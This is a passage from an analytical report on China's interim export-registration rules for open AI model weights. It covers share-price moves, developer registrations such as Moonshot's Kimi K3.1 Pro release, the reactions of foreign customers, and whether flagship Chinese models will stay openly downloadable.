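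The later share-price falls have several possible explanations besides the export rules. Both companies' shares dropped sharply in late October after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, as IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported. Investors seem to have been at least as worried about a strong competitor as about the export rules. Zhipu recovered on 27 October, according to Eastmoney's *Hong Kong's Two Large-Model Stocks Both Rise* (2026), and fell again three days later, according to Eastmoney's *Hong Kong Large-Model Stocks Weaken* (2026). National Business Daily's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Fall* (2026) reported that MiniMax lost 6.7% in early trading on 29 October and that the chip designer Biren lost slightly more, which suggests that AI shares were falling generally that morning.

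Yicai reported the 16 November fall without giving a cause. The fall came on the first trading day after the comment period closed, but no decision on the draft is known to have come out that day, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

Chinese technology shares fell in the week of 20 November as Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and Nvidia suspended some chip shipments to China, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026). These measures could hurt MiniMax more than China's registration scheme does. The company's research spending rose by a third in 2025, mainly because it paid more for cloud services to train its models. If it rents some of that computing power abroad, the American rules could prevent it from building its next model, whereas the Chinese rules affect how it can supply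 a finished one.

### Did other developers follow?

No other large developer, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, appears to have announced a registration by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence about whether they registered, because the interim rules don't require companies to publicise it. Cailian Press quoted an AI start-up founder who expected more makers of open models to register, but the article names none that had.

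The summer's talks about restricting access had not stopped open publication before the draft. In late August, TechNode reported that Zhipu had released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and that Alibaba planned to publish Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both companies had taken part in the talks. However, "Flash" usually refers to smaller, faster models, so these releases are weak evidence of what would happen to a flagship model.

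Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose full weights Moonshot published while the interim duty was in force, is a much better test. IT-Times put it at 3 trillion parameters, 1.5 times the draft's size limit. Under the plain meaning of the rules, Moonshot had to register before uploading the weights. It probably registered without announcing it, since a company already facing American accusations over its previous model would be unlikely to want trouble with Beijing as well.

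Some weeks may have passed between the model's unveiling and the publication of its weights, but that would not show that officials held it back. Moonshot had also scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for a date in July separate from its unveiling, before any duty to register existed.

DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, so the new rules had not prevented the model's launch. But the launch doesn't show whether people abroad can download the weights.

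A tighter licence, such as one that makes large companies pay for commercial use, would be harder to notice than a model that can't be downloaded. A business planning to replace an older Chinese model with a new one therefore has to compare the licences as well as the test scores.

### What have foreign customers done?

Foreign companies have said very little publicly. Some openly depend on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. But no large foreign customer appears to have announced that it was dropping a Chinese model because of the draft or buying one because of the two registrations.

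This makes the Chinese press reports about hesitant customers hard to check. The brokerage analyst whom Cailian Press interviewed thought a working registration procedure would increase trust in Chinese models worldwide. The start-up founder expected small and medium-sized businesses abroad to become more willing to buy. Both predictions are plausible, but both people were anonymous and neither gave an example. The founder sells AI to businesses overseas, so has an interest in reassuring them.

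The controls never covered online access, so many customers had no reason to wait. Companies negotiating for unpublished weights have the most to gain from a clear procedure, and they rarely discuss such deals in public.

The ministries also don't appear to have published the comments they received on the draft, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether developers objected to the top-ten test or whether foreign businesses asked for easier terms for private installations.

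### Will the best models stay open?

Optimists argue that developers now have a procedure and that companies have used it. Ke described the result as strict control of sensitive technology and orderly release of general-purpose open models.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article written before the ministries published the draft, is more cautious. It advises readers to stop assuming that every future model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek will be available worldwide immediately and with downloadable weights. It recommends that companies whose products depend on a Chinese open model have a backup provider and avoid building software that works with only one family of models. The article does not predict that Chinese open models will disappear, and it expects the first real evidence to come from how the big developers release their next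 models.

By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro was an encouraging first sign, but it is only one release. Someone could reasonably accept both views, because the Chinese analysts are describing a registration that any developer can complete today, while Gradient Flow is warning about models that don't exist yet and rules that the ministries can still change.

The main disagreement would be over whether officials will ever refuse an automatic licence for a model that frightens them. If officials refuse even one prominent release, other developers will probably become more careful without being told to.

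Developers may also close their models for ordinary business reasons. MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025, over three times its revenue. Once it publishes a model under a permissive licence, a cloud company can run the same weights and charge less for access, because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training. That competes directly with MiniMax's Open Platform and enterprise services, which grew from a third of its revenue to nearly two thirds in half a year. The more a developer earns from its API, the more revenue it risks by giving the model away. But MiniMax might never have attracted so many API customers without M2's free release.

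This will make the effect of the export rules hard to identify. If DeepSeek kept the weights of its next flagship private and sold access through an API, it could be protecting its income, responding to a quiet request from officials, or both. The rules would be the more likely cause if several developers with different finances stopped releasing the weights of their largest models at about the same time, but still released those of models just under the draft's limits.

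In the meantime, a foreign user can keep a backup cheaply. At one byte per parameter, even Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 3 terabytes, so a company can store its own copy, along with the licence it came with, in case the download disappears. To prepare for new Chinese weights no longer being available, the company would also need to test its software regularly on a model from another country, and the staff time for this would cost more than the storage.
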